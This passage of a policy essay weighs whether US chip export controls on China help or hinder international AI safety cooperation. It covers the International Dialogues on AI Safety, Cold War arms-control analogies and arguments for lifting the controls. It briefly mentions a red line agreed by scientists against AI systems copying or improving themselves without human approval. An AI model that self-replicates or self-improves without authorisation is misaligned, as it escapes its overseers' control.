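Another group of safety advocates would keep the controls and work with China without waiting for them to succeed. Silicon Ranch defends this approach, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety show what it can achieve. Western and Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, first met for these dialogues in England in October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip thresholds. In Beijing the following March, participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should never cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

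That was two and a half years before Amodei named self-improving AI as his first reason for slowing down. Scientists from both countries had identified the danger together while the controls were in force, without having to take a position on who should have the chips. However, their red lines were not legally binding on governments or companies.

The Cold War offers some support for separating the two subjects, since Western governments kept restricting technology exports to the Soviet Union while they negotiated over nuclear weapons. The Toda Peace Institute, in a reply to Amodei, wants negotiators to use that experience to design checks that work "during periods of rivalry and low trust". It also argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale he describes, and wants the United Nations involved. Belfield and MIRI both give the United States a leading role, so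 involving the United Nations would reduce American control over the process as well as include China.

Remote access once let the US combine chip controls with some engagement with China. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column from December 2026, argues that letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off that took customers away from Chinese chipmakers and potentially let Washington see the data going in and out. The November rule on remote access reduces that opportunity. The columnist also notes that foreign-policy journals now call for the two countries to manage AI together, but sees little evidence that China is interested.

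### Giving up the controls

Some people who want to drop the controls share MIRI's aim of an international pause but think the controls make Beijing less likely to cooperate, as Qian and the Cairo Review essay argue. Effective altruists who take this position also ask why anyone should be confident that an American superintelligence would turn out well. Without that confidence, a longer American lead is much less valuable.

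They add that the controls could make Americans less willing to sign a deal. An equal limit on both countries would require the leading country to wait for the other or give up some of its own capability. If the controls had extended the US lead from four months to ten, the United States would have to give up ten months instead of four, which any president would find harder to defend.

Other safety advocates reply that access to chips is the best thing Washington has to offer, so it should lift the controls only as part of an agreement. If it lifts them first, China can take the chips and refuse the limits. Those who favor lifting them first answer that China won't begin serious talks while US policy is meant to keep it behind. They also think Chinese leaders are determined never again to let foreigners exploit the country's technological weakness, as the imperial powers did in the nineteenth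 century.

Trump didn't present the H20 and H200 sales as a gesture towards an AI agreement, so they were not a fair test of conceding first. But Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the chips suggests that a concession now would be worth less than safety advocates on either side assumed.

Some people who want to drop the controls also point out that the superpowers agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. That is true of SALT, which is a problem for Amodei because he uses it as his model while asking for the largest possible lead. But the United States still had far more nuclear weapons when the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect, and did not limit either side's arsenal. By analogy, China might accept a ban on AI-assisted biological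 weapons while it is behind, but refuse a cap on AI capabilities until it catches up.
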